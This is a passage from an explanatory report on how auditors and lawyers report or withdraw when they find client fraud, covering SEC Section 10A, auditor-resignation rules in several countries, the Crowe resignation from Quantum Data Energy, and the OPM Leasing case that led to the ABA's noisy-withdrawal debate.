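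Outsiders have had trouble getting better information. The journalist Francine McKenna (2012) asked the SEC for copies of the reports from 2007 to September 2011 and the number for each year. The SEC withheld everything, citing the confidentiality of the reports and of its investigations, although it had already published the total for 2007.

### Why there are so few

A low number of reports to the SEC could mean that the section works well or that auditors avoid it. Suppose auditors discover 100 material illegal acts in a year. If companies remedy 95 and the rest are reported, the SEC receives five reports. If companies remedy only 50 and auditors avoid reporting 45 of the rest, the SEC also receives five.

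The AICPA favored the first explanation. It told GAO that managers or directors, often with their lawyers' help, usually deal with an illegal act promptly once the auditor raises it. The AICPA had not studied the question and had an obvious interest in the answer, but its explanation is plausible because a company that corrects its accounts can avoid a report to its regulator. The SEC also thinks the threat of a report gives auditors leverage over management.

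The conditions for a report are also narrow. In its *Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (1999), the SEC expected companies to meet them only rarely. But the first step, looking into possible illegal acts, is very broad. Skadden (2007), a law firm, points out that on a strict reading an auditor would have to look into possible misconduct by an employee even if it had nothing to do with the employee's job. Most of what auditors find at that stage will never be material, and management can stop the process before the board report by correcting the problem.

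Some auditors probably resign before they reach the three conclusions. Section 10A explicitly requires an auditor to report after resigning if it resigned because the company failed to notify the SEC. GAO said more broadly that Section 10A still applies if the auditor resigns, but an auditor that leaves with only a suspicion may have no conclusions to report. EY's letter to Super Micro, for example, described a loss of trust and did not allege an illegal act.

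Auditor resignations at Chinese companies in 2011 show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether an auditor has reported to the SEC. In two months, more than 24 companies based in China filed 8-Ks that reported auditor resignations, accounting irregularities or both. Some of the auditors wrote in their resignation letters that the circumstances could constitute illegal acts under Section 10A. McKenna asked how many of them had also reported to the SEC, but she couldn't find out because the reports were confidential. The phrase "could constitute" matches the first step of Section 10A, so these auditors may have resigned without ever having to report. Investors still learned more from the public letters than they would have from confidential reports.

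The remaining explanation is that auditors fail to report when they should. GAO's figures give some reason to suspect this. The SEC processed about 600 enforcement cases in its latest fiscal year, and about 138 of them (roughly 23%) involved accounting or auditing, but it had received only 29 Section 10A reports in more than seven years.

That gap doesn't show that auditors concealed what they knew, because they may have missed many of the problems and so had nothing to report. SEC staff also checked for missing reports by reading the 8-Ks that companies filed when they changed auditors and the notices that audit firms sent when they lost a client.

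The narrow conditions are the best-supported explanation, since they are written into the law and the SEC predicted their effect, but the other explanations could also be true. To estimate how often auditors leave early or fail to report, someone would need to compare the SEC's confidential records with frauds that were later proven and check what each auditor knew at the time.

### Action against auditors who fail to comply

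The SEC brought its first cases against auditors for failing to report under Section 10A on October 31, 2000, and had brought seven by May 2003. Six had settled by then. In five of those, the auditors agreed to be suspended from practicing before the SEC for one to ten years, and in the sixth they paid penalties. Some auditors also faced other charges, such as falsely stating that a client's accounts followed accounting principles. These cases indicate that some auditors failed to report, but seven cases in the more than seven years after Section 10A became law are too few to suggest how many others did.

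A later case concerned auditors' failure to look properly for illegal acts. In April 2011 the SEC and the PCAOB announced settlements with five Indian firms in the PricewaterhouseCoopers network over their audits of Satyam, an Indian company whose accounts were fraudulent. An auditor normally checks important balances by asking a third party, such as a bank, to confirm them. The PCAOB found that two of the firms had repeatedly broken its rules in the Satyam audits, and that their failures in this confirmation process contributed directly to their missing the fraud.

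The SEC sanctioned the firms under Section 10A(a), which requires audits to include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that directly and materially affect the accounts. It did not accuse them of discovering the fraud and hiding it. McKenna noted that the SEC had in effect accepted that the auditors did not know about the fraud, while Indian courts were still considering whether they did. It is usually easier to prove that an auditor failed to do a required check than to prove what it knew. Without Section 10A(a), an auditor could avoid the duty to report by not looking hard.

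McKenna also asked the SEC how many actions it had brought between January 2007 and September 2011 against auditors for failing to report illegal acts. The SEC searched its records and found none. The absence is striking because the period included the financial crisis, although the search may have missed some cases.

The largest audit firms may have had less reason than others to fear SEC enforcement. *The SEC's Enforcement Record against Auditors* (Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal, 2017) examined enforcement from 1996 to 2009 and found that the agency was significantly less likely to name one of the largest firms as a defendant, even after controlling for the severity of the violation and the kinds of companies those firms audit. The study covers enforcement against auditors in general, not just under Section 10A.

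### The PCAOB's attempt to widen auditors' duties

In June 2023 the PCAOB proposed a new standard on how auditors should deal with a client's noncompliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR). The PCAOB had adopted the existing standard from the AICPA two decades earlier as a temporary measure. According to *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* (Ho, 2024), the proposal would have covered intentional and unintentional violations, from accounting fraud to other breaches that might have a material effect on the accounts.

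Audit firms, companies and stock exchanges strongly opposed the new rule. They argued that the existing rule worked, and that the new one would make auditors responsible for legal compliance, which is outside their expertise. The objection about expertise has some merit. An auditor can recognize a false invoice but may need a lawyer to tell whether a factory has violated its environmental permit, and the client would pay for that advice.

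The proposal's supporters thought auditors were missing too much. The Consumer Federation of America cited a study that found only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The study estimated the cost of corporate fraud at 1.6% of companies' equity value a year, or $830 billion in 2021. Those figures show that fraud is a large problem, but not how much of it auditors would have found under the new standard, or at what cost.

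Detecting more violations would not necessarily have produced many more reports to the SEC. The PCAOB can tell auditors to look harder, but the three conclusions that trigger a report are set by statute in Section 10A, and only Congress can change them. If companies remedied most of the additional violations, the main effect would be inside those companies and in their accounts.

The PCAOB's *News Releases* list a March 6, 2024 virtual roundtable on the proposal. That November, the board's staff instead published guidance on auditors' existing duties, and a spokesperson confirmed that the board would take no further action on the proposal that year. Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant, called the decision "a total capitulation to the large auditing firms".

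The board has not adopted the standard since, and the political climate has become less favorable to it. Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* reports that the PCAOB later withdrew rules that would have required audit firms to disclose more about themselves. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) describes a board "under siege" since the start of the second Trump administration, and an SEC intent on deregulation. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports that a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026.

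The PCAOB could still return to the subject. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that on June 23, 2026, the board asked the public for the first time what its standard-setting agenda should contain. It accepted comments until August 7. The board also asked whether to change its general approach to setting standards, so it looks unlikely to revive the 2023 text in its original form.

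## Rules on auditor resignations outside the United States

An auditor that resigns from an American company can often leave without telling anyone why. Britain requires most auditors who leave early to give written reasons. India also restricts when they can resign. In Canada, the old and new auditors comment on the company's account of the change. South Africa requires auditors to report suspected wrongdoing to their regulator whether or not they resign. In Australia, the auditor of a public company needs permission to resign.

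### When a British auditor must give reasons

Sections 519 to 525 of the *Companies Act 2006* govern an auditor's departure from a British company. The strictest rules cover public interest companies, which are banks, insurers and companies with shares or bonds on a UK regulated market, such as the London Stock Exchange's Main Market. An auditor leaving such a company must always send the company a statement of reasons, even if the auditor is leaving only because its term has ended.

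The auditor of any other company doesn't need a statement if it leaves at the normal time of year. For a private company, that is the end of the period for appointing auditors. For a public company, it is the end of the shareholders' meeting that considers the accounts. An auditor can also leave earlier without a statement if it knows of nothing that shareholders or creditors should hear about and all its reasons are on a short list of exempt ones:

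- The auditor is giving up statutory audit work altogether.
- The company no longer needs an audit.
- The company is a subsidiary, and the auditor of the whole group is taking over. This counts only if the group auditor also audits the group's other UK subsidiaries.
- The company is going into liquidation.

Low fees and a risky client are not on the list, so an auditor that resigns over either must say so.

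The Act distinguishes an auditor's reasons for leaving from other "matters" connected with its departure. Suppose an auditor leaves because the fee no longer covers its costs, but it has also noticed that the company is slow to hand over bank records. The delay is a connected matter, and the auditor must describe it if it thinks shareholders or creditors need to know.

If the auditor of an ordinary company thinks that neither its reasons for leaving nor any connected matter needs the attention of the company's members or creditors, it must say so in its statement. The statement then stays largely private, because the company doesn't have to circulate it and the auditor doesn't have to file it publicly. The auditor of a public interest company doesn't have this option.

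Parliament has tightened the rule over time. Under the Companies Act 1985, an auditor had to describe the circumstances of its departure only if it thought shareholders or creditors should know about them. According to the explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, the new law required auditors of quoted companies to explain the circumstances in every case. Since October 2015, the Act has required "reasons" instead of circumstances. The British studies published in 1999 therefore examined resignations under a weaker rule than today's.

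### Who sees the statement, and how a company can stop it

A resigning auditor must send its statement to the company with its notice of resignation, and send a copy to the audit regulator at the same time. The regulator is the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) for public interest companies and, for other companies, the professional body that supervises the auditor, such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW).

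The company then has 14 days to send the statement to everyone entitled to receive its accounts, including its shareholders, or to ask a court for permission not to. The court can grant permission only if it finds that the auditor is using the statement "to secure needless publicity for defamatory matter". The company must therefore show both that the statement is defamatory and that the publicity is needless. If the company wins, the court may order the auditor to pay some or all of the company's legal costs. The company must still tell the same people what the court decided, so shareholders learn that the auditor made a statement that the company doesn't have to send them. If the company loses or drops the case, it has another 14 days to send the statement.

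The auditor also files a copy at Companies House, the public register of British companies. If the company has not gone to court within 21 days, the auditor must file the copy within the next seven days.

The regulator already has its copy of the statement and keeps it despite any court order. It may pass the statement to the government and to the authorities that deal with defective accounts.

When an auditor leaves before the normal time, the company must usually send the regulator its own notice within 28 days, stating what it believes the auditor's reasons were. If it agrees with the auditor's statement, it can endorse a copy of that instead. Unlike under Item 304, the auditor writes first, and the company's version may reach only the regulator.

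An auditor or company that breaks these rules commits a criminal offense punishable by a fine, unless it took all reasonable steps to comply.

### Crowe's resignation from Quantum Data Energy

On April 28, 2026, the accounting firm Crowe resigned as auditor of Quantum Data Energy, a small British electricity generator listed on the Main Market. The company had to publish its audited 2025 accounts by April 30.

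The company announced the resignation the next day in *Resignation of Auditor* (2026). It said it had received Crowe's notification under section 519, that the resignation was "entirely unexpected", and that the audit had been on track to finish on time. It did not give Crowe's reasons. In *Temporary Suspension and Amendment to Equity Fundraise* (2026), published the same day, the company asked to suspend trading in its shares from May 1 because it was about to miss the deadline. On April 30, the last day of trading, the shares fell 19% to 1.2 pence, according to Stock Analysis' *Quantum Data Energy Earnings Call Transcripts*. Some of that fall probably came from investors selling before the suspension.

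Quantum is a public interest company, so the Act's full timetable applied.

| What the Act required | Time allowed | Last day in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Crowe sends its statement to the company and the FRC | With the resignation | April 28 |
| The company sends the statement to shareholders or applies to a court | 14 days from receipt | May 12 |
| Crowe files the statement at Companies House, unless it has heard of a court application | 21 days, then 7 more | May 25 |
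| The company tells the FRC what it believes the reasons were | 28 days | May 25 |

On June 3, ACF Equity Research's *New Auditor & FRC Approval* (2026) reported that no statement from Crowe was visible at Companies House and inferred that Crowe had given no reason. But the company had already announced that it had received a section 519 notification, and it later disputed the reasons in it. The company also paid ACF for its research. The statement could have been missing from the register because Crowe filed late, Companies House was slow to publish it, or the company had applied to a court, although the company's announcements of April 29 and June 18 mention no application.

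The company responded on June 18 in *Company's Response to Former Auditor Resignation* (2026). It called Crowe's reasons "vague and expressed in hedged terms" and rejected them categorically, but again did not publish them. It had asked Crowe for details and received none, and it was considering legal action. Investors who relied on these announcements could not judge whether the reasons were vague or whether the company had answered them. Super Micro also disagreed with its auditor, but quoted EY's letter in its filing.

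In its defense, the company said that Crowe's lead partner had emailed the chief executive and the chairman of the audit committee on April 23 about finishing the audit, and expected to meet the committee the following week. It said nobody at Crowe had warned the board of a problem that might prevent completion. It also pointed out that Crowe faced regulatory fines and court cases of its own.

The emails are good evidence that the lead partner expected to finish, but weaker evidence that Crowe had no serious concern on April 28. Something may have come up in the final days, or more senior people at the firm may have overruled the partner. Crowe's own regulatory troubles are consistent with it resigning to reduce its own risk, since a firm under scrutiny has more reason to drop a doubtful client. But they could also have made Crowe more careful about a real problem.

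Crowe stayed on as auditor of the company's subsidiaries. It would probably have resigned from those too if it had distrusted everything management told it, so its concern may have been limited to the parent company or its accounts.

*Appointment of New Auditor* (2026) reported that Quantum, as part of its search for a successor, had asked Crowe for "professional clearance", the customary exchange in which a new auditor asks the old one whether there is any reason to refuse the job. *Appointment of New Auditor Finalised* (2026) named Parker Russell as the successor on June 2. The company later said that both Parker Russell and the FRC had considered Crowe's reasons and the company's reply before they cleared the appointment. This suggests that neither saw a reason to block the new audit, but the company is the only source for this account. Sections 519 to 525 also give the FRC no power to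 approve a company's choice of auditor.

Parker Russell finished the work, and Quantum's *Annual Financial Report* came out on August 5, more than three months late. It showed revenue of about £1.6 million and a loss of about £1.5 million. Trading resumed on September 24 after a suspension of nearly five months, according to *Restoration of Listing* (2026).

The delay led the company to cancel the second stage of a share sale, which had depended on trading resuming by July 15, as the company explained in *Audit Timeline & Fundraise Update* (2026). AJ Bell's *Quantum Data Energy narrows first-half loss as revenue rises* (2026) reports that administrative costs also more than doubled in the first half of 2026, partly because of higher audit fees.

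If the company did nothing wrong, it was badly harmed by a decision it could neither foresee nor effectively answer. But most of this harm came from the missing audit, and a silent resignation on the same day would have caused that part too. The completed audit doesn't show that Crowe was mistaken, since Parker Russell may have obtained documents or corrections that Crowe never received.

### Why British reasons are often vague

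The main objection to the British rule is that it leads auditors to give formulaic reasons. Crowe also resigned from Supply@ME Capital (2024), which did publish the reason, that Crowe had reassessed the risks and was no longer willing to act. An auditor could give that reason because it suspected fraud or because it had raised its standards for all clients. Investors can learn from it that the problem was risk and not, say, fees, but little more.

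Auditors have good reason to keep their statements brief. A specific accusation could lead to a lawsuit, or to a court application that ends with the auditor paying the company's legal costs. Defamation law gives some protection to people who make statements under a legal duty, but sections 519 to 525 provide no immunity comparable to what Section 10A gives American auditors for their reports to the SEC. Standard wording also saves effort. Guidance from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), another professional body, includes example statements, which make compliance easier but may encourage firms to copy them.

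The profession accepts that there is a problem. ICAEW's *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements* suggests steps auditors can take without a change in the law, starting with working out exactly which rules apply and when the statement is due. On another page, ICAEW tells auditors to consider, as a separate step, whether there are matters to report, which should make it harder to give only a one-line reason.

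Supporters of the rule can reply that the FRC also reads the statement, and can ask an auditor what "reassessed the risks" means and compare the answer with the company's notice. An auditor that conceals its real reasons is also breaking the law, although a prosecutor would find it hard to prove what those reasons were. This defence of the rule holds only if the FRC follows up, and the public usually can't tell whether it has. Quantum's shareholders learned that the FRC had looked at the dispute only because the company chose to tell them.

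### India: finish the work before leaving

A resignation like Crowe's would break the rule that India's securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), introduced in a circular of October 18, 2019. Several Indian companies had recently lost their auditors at short notice. In May 2018, for example, Deloitte left the drinks maker Manpasand Beverages days before the company's board was due to approve the annual results. SEBI also objected to auditors quitting before finishing the year's audit and giving "pre-occupation", meaning too much other work, as the reason.

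The circular covers listed companies and their major subsidiaries. An auditor must finish certain work before resigning, and how much depends on when it resigns. Indian listed companies publish quarterly results after a limited review, which is less thorough than an audit.

| When the auditor wants to resign | What it must complete first |
|---|---|
| Up to 45 days after a quarter ends | Its report on that quarter |
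| More than 45 days after a quarter ends | Its reports on that quarter and the next |
| After signing its reports on the first three quarters | Its report on the last quarter and the audit of the full year |

If a company's financial year starts in April, an auditor that decides to leave on July 20 must first report on April to June. An auditor that decides on August 20 must also report on July to September, so it can't leave before October. An auditor that has become legally disqualified from acting is exempt. The company has to write these conditions into the auditor's terms of appointment, so they bind the auditor by contract.

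The circular also requires an auditor that is considering resigning to explain its concerns to the audit committee and provide the relevant documents. The auditor must go directly to the committee's chair without waiting for the next meeting. If management has withheld information, the auditor must list what it requested.

When the auditor resigns, it fills in a standard form. If it resigned because information was missing, it must state whether management was responsible, whether the gap could significantly affect the accounts, and whether it tried other ways to get the evidence. It must also say whether the same information was missing in earlier periods and, if so, on what basis it signed the audit reports for those periods. That question is awkward for an auditor that tolerated a problem for years and now wants to blame the company. The auditor also confirms that it had no other material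 reason for leaving. The company must send the detailed reasons to the stock exchanges within 24 hours of receiving them. Under India's Companies Act 2013, the auditor must separately file its reasons with the companies registrar within 30 days. SEBI uses a similar declaration for independent directors.

Deloitte's resignation from Adani Ports in August 2023 shows how the rule works. Deloitte completed its review of the April to June quarter on August 8 and resigned on August 12, two days before the deadline for leaving without reviewing another quarter. In its published letter, Deloitte said it did not audit enough of the other listed Adani companies and wanted a wider role. It had already qualified its opinion on the previous year's accounts because it could not fully check some transactions. The company's audit committee replied that Deloitte's reasons for resigning were unconvincing.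 Investors could therefore read both sides, and they had auditor-reviewed figures for the latest quarter, which Quantum's shareholders did not. But Adani Ports was a large company under intense scrutiny after a short seller's report, so the same form may produce much less information at a small company.

Auditors' strongest objection is that the rule makes them keep working for months with management they no longer believe, while their names stay attached to the company. SEBI's answer is that an auditor without enough evidence can disclaim an opinion, which means formally reporting that it can't reach one. EY would probably have had to do this under a similar rule, since it left Super Micro with the annual audit unfinished. Investors would then have learned which year's accounts were in doubt and perhaps which evidence was missing. This answer works well for investors but less well for the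 auditor, which bears the cost and legal risk of the extra work and may have to rely on the same client to pay for it.

### Canada: three accounts in one package

Canada's rule, section 4.11 of National Instrument 51-102, resembles Item 304 but requires the company to collect each party's account before publication. The following steps apply after an auditor resigns or the company dismisses it.

1. Within three days, the company writes a notice of the change and sends it to the former auditor.
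2. Within seven days of the departure, the former auditor should return a letter to the regulators. For each statement in the notice, it must say that it agrees, that it disagrees and why, or that it has no basis for either.
3. The audit committee or board reviews the letter and approves the notice.
4. Within 14 days of the departure, the company files the notice and the letter publicly.

When the new auditor takes over, it writes a similar letter about the notice. These documents make up the "reporting package". If the company does not file the package, the auditor must say so in writing and send the regulator a copy.

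The notice need not give a reason for the change, but it must disclose any "reportable events", which in Canada include disagreements, certain consultations with the new auditor before its appointment, and unresolved issues. An unresolved issue is one that could materially affect the accounts, that the auditor raised with the company, and that was still open when the auditor left. If the auditor is no longer willing to be associated with the accounts, as happened with EY at Super Micro, that also counts as an unresolved issue. The company must also describe any reportable event in a news release.

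The notice must also state whether the auditor resigned on its own initiative or at the company's request. This exposes dismissals presented as resignations, but an auditor that chose to leave can still be reported as dismissed.

Most notices are formulaic. Data Watts Partners' *Data Watts Announces Change of Auditor* (2026) reported that the accounting firm MNP had resigned on February 27 and that another firm had taken over the same day. The company said that MNP's reports contained no reservations and that there were no reportable events. In May, Quantum Secure Encryption Corp. (2026) announced that it was replacing its auditor with MNP, and used nearly the same denials. Neither announcement explains why the old auditor left.

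Standard denials can still be useful if auditors refuse to endorse false ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 out of 1,000 departing auditors have serious concerns. If 30 of the 50 insist on a reportable event, and 10 of the other 950 report one over something minor, then a reportable event means a 75% chance of serious concerns. A denial lowers the chance from 5% to about 2%. If only five of the 50 insist, a denial lowers it only to 4.6%, which is too small a change to matter to investors. The value of a Canadian denial therefore depends on the former auditor's letter. The auditor has to respond to each statement, so it can't avoid the question by writing a general letter. But as under Item 304, a suspicion that the auditor never raised with the company is not a reportable event.

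### South Africa: report the irregularity, not the exit

South African law has a duty that doesn't depend on the auditor leaving. Section 45 of the Auditing Profession Act 2005 applies when an auditor has reason to believe that someone who manages a client has committed a "reportable irregularity". This is an unlawful act or omission that meets at least one of three conditions:

- It has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial loss to the client or to its shareholders, creditors or investors.
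- It is fraudulent or amounts to theft.
- It is a material breach of a manager's duty of loyalty and care to the client or its owners.

The auditor must report to the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors without delay, and then has three days to tell the client's board and give it a copy of the report. Within 30 days of the first report, the auditor must discuss the matter with the client's board, hear its response and send the regulator a second report. In the second report, the auditor must conclude that there was no irregularity, that the irregularity has stopped and the client has taken adequate steps to prevent or recover losses, or that the irregularity is continuing. If it is continuing, the regulator must pass the details to any other authority concerned, such as the central bank or the tax service.

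For example, an auditor that reports on March 2, 2026 must tell the client's board by March 5 and send its second report by April 1. Under Section 10A, an American auditor would first have to give the company a chance to fix the problem or report it.

In South Africa, an auditor's duty to report an irregularity arises as soon as it has reason to believe one occurred, so resigning after that doesn't remove the duty. An auditor could still resign while it has only a vague unease. The maximum penalty for failing to report is ten years in prison, which gives auditors a strong incentive to report in doubtful cases.

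The South African regulator has received several hundred reports from auditors in some years, whereas the SEC receives fewer than ten a year under Section 10A. The comparison overstates the difference in how much fraud reaches the regulators, because the South African duty to report also covers private companies, and many of the reports concern unpaid taxes or breaches of company law. Still, it suggests that American auditors report so little partly because of how Congress wrote Section 10A, not only because they are reluctant to accuse their clients.

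A duty this broad can harm innocent companies, since the auditor has to report before management has had a formal chance to reply. The law's main safeguard is the second report, which can clear a company with a good explanation within a month, before the regulator involves anyone else. The company may still have to pay for lawyers and extra audit work in the meantime. A regulator that handles hundreds of reports, many about late tax payments, may also be slow to notice the serious ones.

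### Australia and Singapore: permission to resign

Some countries require auditors to get a regulator's consent before resigning. Under section 329 of Australia's Corporations Act 2001, the auditor of a public company must apply to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), state its reasons and tell the company that it has applied. The resignation takes effect when ASIC consents, or on a later date set by ASIC or the auditor. ASIC has generally preferred auditors to leave at the annual meeting, where shareholders can ask questions, and has expected a good reason for leaving at other times, such as ill health or a loss of independence. Singapore has a similar rule for auditors of public interest companies who want to resign before their term ends. As in India, an auditor could have to keep a client it doesn't trust, but a regulator that knows the reasons can let it leave,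 which isn't possible under a fixed timetable. Australian auditors can also be more candid than British ones, because nobody can use what they write in the application as evidence against them or sue them for it. But the public doesn't automatically see those reasons, so investors depend on ASIC to act on them.

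## Lawyers who withdrew before 2002

Although auditors who leave a client can often report fraud to a regulator or a successor, an American lawyer in 1980 who discovered a client's fraud usually had to keep it secret from regulators and successors alike. The lawyers for O.P.M. Leasing Services, a New York computer-leasing company, learned of a large fraud and left quietly, so the law firm that replaced them unknowingly helped the fraud continue.

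### OPM Leasing

Mordecai Weissman founded OPM in 1970, and Myron Goodman soon joined him as a partner. The company borrowed money to buy computers, leased them to customers such as AT&T and General Motors, and used the leases as security for more loans. OPM's bankruptcy trustee found that the company never made money, according to *The Client-Fraud Dilemma* (Krach, 1987). It pledged the same computers for several loans at once, and from 1979 it forged signatures and inflated the value of its leases to borrow more.

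The law firm Singer Hutner had represented OPM since 1971. OPM provided more than 60% of the firm's revenue, and one of the firm's lawyers sat on OPM's board. Quimbee's *In re O.P.M. Leasing Services, Inc* puts the firm's total fees from OPM at about $7.9 million.

On June 12, 1980, Goodman told the firm that he might have carried out "wrongful transactions". OPM's chief in-house accountant had sent the firm a letter about the fraud the same day, but Goodman got hold of it before anyone read it. He refused to return the letter or explain further unless the firm promised him complete confidentiality. The firm refused because it also represented Weissman and the company. The accountant then told the lawyers in person that OPM had committed a multimillion-dollar fraud, that they had written opinion letters based on false documents, and that OPM probably couldn't survive without more fraud.

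Singer Hutner hired two outside experts on legal ethics, Joseph McLaughlin and Henry Putzel. They gave the firm four pieces of advice:

- It could keep OPM as a client if Goodman assured it that all wrongdoing had stopped.
- It had neither a duty nor a right to disclose the false leases, because that fraud was in the past.
- It should ask Goodman for a full account, but not press him too hard.
- It should make OPM certify in writing that each new transaction was legitimate.

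The last safeguard was weak because it relied on the word of a company run by the man who had just confessed. After June 1980, OPM borrowed another $70 million on fraudulent leases.

The firm voted to withdraw in September 1980 and finished handing over its work in December. It told anyone who asked that the two sides had agreed to part. Its advisers said it could not warn the lawyers who replaced it, and Putzel told one partner not to warn even a close friend. The new lawyers closed six more fraudulent financings, worth over $15 million.

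OPM filed for bankruptcy in March 1981. Krach puts the total borrowed on fraudulent leases at more than $196 million. Taylor writes in *Ethics and The Law* that Goodman and Weissman pleaded guilty to defrauding lenders of more than $210 million. Goodman received 12 years in prison and Weissman 10.

The trustee accepted that McLaughlin and Putzel had acted in good faith, but called their advice "the worst possible" for OPM, its lenders, the new lawyers and Singer Hutner itself. Putzel maintained that the advice was correct given what they knew at the time. He had a point about how little the rules let lawyers disclose, but confidentiality did not require Singer Hutner to give a misleading reason for leaving. Declining to discuss the reason would have kept Goodman's secrets and given the new lawyers cause to ask questions.

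Singer Hutner could speak more freely once OPM was bankrupt, because in June 1981 the bankruptcy judge ordered the firm to talk to the trustee in confidence. Goodman and Weissman appealed, but by the time Judge Edward Weinfeld upheld the order, the lenders had already lost their money.

### The 1983 vote and the comment to Rule 1.6

When OPM collapsed, the American Bar Association (ABA) was already rewriting its model rules for lawyers through a committee known as the Kutak Commission. The law professor Geoffrey Hazard was the main drafter. Hodes (2019), in *Reflections on a Thirty-Five Year Collaboration*, recalls that Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, was by far the most controversial provision.

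The commission's draft of Rule 1.6 would have allowed, but not required, lawyers to reveal a client's confidences for two purposes connected with fraud. The first was to prevent substantial injury to someone else's finances or property, which would have let Singer Hutner warn lenders about new loans. The second was to rectify the consequences of a crime or fraud that the client had used the lawyer's services to commit, which would have let the firm tell lenders about the old loans.

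Taylor's article about OPM appeared in *The New York Times Magazine* in January 1983. The ABA's House of Delegates rejected both exceptions in February. The rule it approved let lawyers reveal confidences to prevent a crime likely to cause imminent death or substantial bodily harm, or to defend themselves in a dispute over their work, but not to prevent financial fraud.

Many lawyers were unhappy with the result. When the House adopted the full set of rules that August, it settled on a compromise, which Pope, in *Rule 1.6 and the noisy withdrawal*, calls a loophole. It left the text of Rule 1.6 alone but added a passage to the official comment, which explains how to read the rule. According to the comment, the rule does not stop lawyers from telling others that they have withdrawn. They can also retract or "disaffirm" an opinion or other document, which means stating that they no longer stand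 behind it.

Although the comment created no express exception for fraud, it gave lawyers a way to warn people. A lawyer still could not tell a bank that a client had forged contracts, but could write, "I no longer represent this client, and I withdraw my opinion of January 12." The letter contained no facts about the client's conduct, so the bank had to infer what had probably happened.

The compromise had weak authority because a comment can interpret a rule but can't overrule it. Arkansas dealt with this in 1985 by moving the sentence into the rule itself (*Matter of Arkansas Bar Ass'n*, Justia). Maryland adopted both exceptions the ABA had rejected, effective in 1987. Pope writes that most states that adopted the new rules allowed lawyers to disclose client fraud to prevent it, rectify it, or both.

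The ABA took longer to let lawyers disclose a client's fraud. In August 1991 its ethics committee proposed allowing disclosure if the client had used the lawyer's services to commit the fraud, but its House of Delegates rejected this by a wide margin. The House accepted such exceptions to confidentiality only in August 2003, a year after Congress, in Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, had told the SEC to write its own rules for lawyers.

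### Formal Opinion 92-366

In 1992 the ethics committee tried to settle what the comment allowed. Its Formal Opinion 92-366 concerned a lawyer whose opinion letter had helped a client borrow money from a bank. Daly (2000), in *‘Noisy Withdrawal’ from Client’s Fraud*, describes a version of the facts in which the lawyer writes that the client's contracts with its customers are enforceable, then later learns that some were fraudulently altered. The client admits this but won't tell the bank.

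The committee's answer depended on whether the fraud was over.

| Situation | Withdrawal | Disaffirmance |
|---|---|---|
| The client is using the lawyer's work for fraud, or intends to | Required | Allowed |
| The fraud is complete, and the lawyer has no reason to expect more | Allowed | Not allowed |

In the first situation, the lawyer may disaffirm documents even if this might reveal confidences, according to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods. ABI's *Noisy Withdrawals Urban Bankruptcy Legend or Invaluable Ethical Tool* emphasizes that disaffirmance was optional. A lawyer could comply with the opinion by withdrawing silently, as long as this was enough to avoid assisting the fraud.

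A client might also fire the lawyer first, or the lawyer might learn of the fraud after finishing the work. The committee did not think either situation should protect the client. According to the New Hampshire Bar Association, the committee reasoned that a client who openly intends to keep using the lawyer's work is in effect continuing the relationship, so the lawyer can still withdraw and disaffirm the work.

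Some members of the committee strongly dissented. ABI reports that they would not have let the lawyer disavow any work on the facts presented. They had good grounds, because the rule had no exception for financial fraud and the House of Delegates had refused to add one only a year earlier. The majority could reply that the House had also approved the comment, which would mean very little if lawyers could not use it in a case like this one.

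The 1992 opinion would have helped only partly in the OPM case. Singer Hutner's advisers regarded the false leases as a completed fraud, in which case the opinion would have barred the firm from disaffirming its letters. The accountant's warning that OPM needed more fraud to survive suggested that the fraud was not over, but the firm earned most of its income from OPM and so had a strong reason to believe Goodman instead.

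### A lender who is still relying on the letter

The following example is invented. In January, a lawyer writes to a bank that her client's contracts with ten customers are enforceable. The bank relies on the letter to open a $10 million credit line, and by June the client has drawn $4 million. The lawyer then discovers that the client altered three of the contracts before she read them.

1. She urges the client to tell the bank. It refuses, and says that it will draw the other $6 million in July.
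2. She must withdraw, because the client is about to use her letter to get more money by fraud.
3. She may write to the bank that she no longer represents the client and that the bank should not rely on her January letter.
4. The bank calls to ask why. She declines to answer.
5. The bank stops lending and asks to see the original contracts.

Suppose instead that the client borrowed the $10 million as a single loan in January and wants no more. The fraud may then count as complete, in which case the ABA's opinion would forbid the lawyer to disaffirm her letter. A warning would still help the bank, because it could demand better security or early repayment while the client still had some money.

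New York had an express rule that dealt with this case better. As Daly explains, a lawyer there could withdraw an opinion if she believed someone was still relying on it, and if it was based on materially inaccurate information or the client was using it to further a crime or fraud. The lawyer could therefore act even after the client had finished the fraud, as long as the bank still relied on her letter. But she could only withdraw the letter, not describe what the client had done. If the client had told her it planned another criminal fraud, a separate exception would have let her reveal that plan.

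New York's test was hard to apply. The lawyer might not know whether the bank still relied on her letter, and asking could alert the bank. If she acted on a suspicion of fraud that turned out to be wrong, the client might sue her. Daly found no reported court decisions on the provision by 2000, and few anecdotes of lawyers using it. She thought these risks might explain why lawyers rarely used it, but suggested that they might also have threatened disaffirmance to make clients correct the problem privately. A low number of reports to the SEC under Section 10A is ambiguous in the same way.

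Noisy withdrawal is easier in bankruptcy court, where a company's lawyer needs the judge's permission to leave. ABI advises a lawyer whose client won't correct a fraud to request permission urgently, cite the ethics rules that prevent them from continuing, and disavow any tainted documents if necessary. Creditors who see the request can ask the judge to order an examination of the company or appoint a trustee to take it over. A bank that receives a lawyer's letter has fewer ways to find out what went wrong.

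### Pressure from regulators

While the ABA debated what lawyers were allowed to disclose, federal regulators argued that lawyers had to do more to stop their clients' misconduct. Three cases became especially well known.

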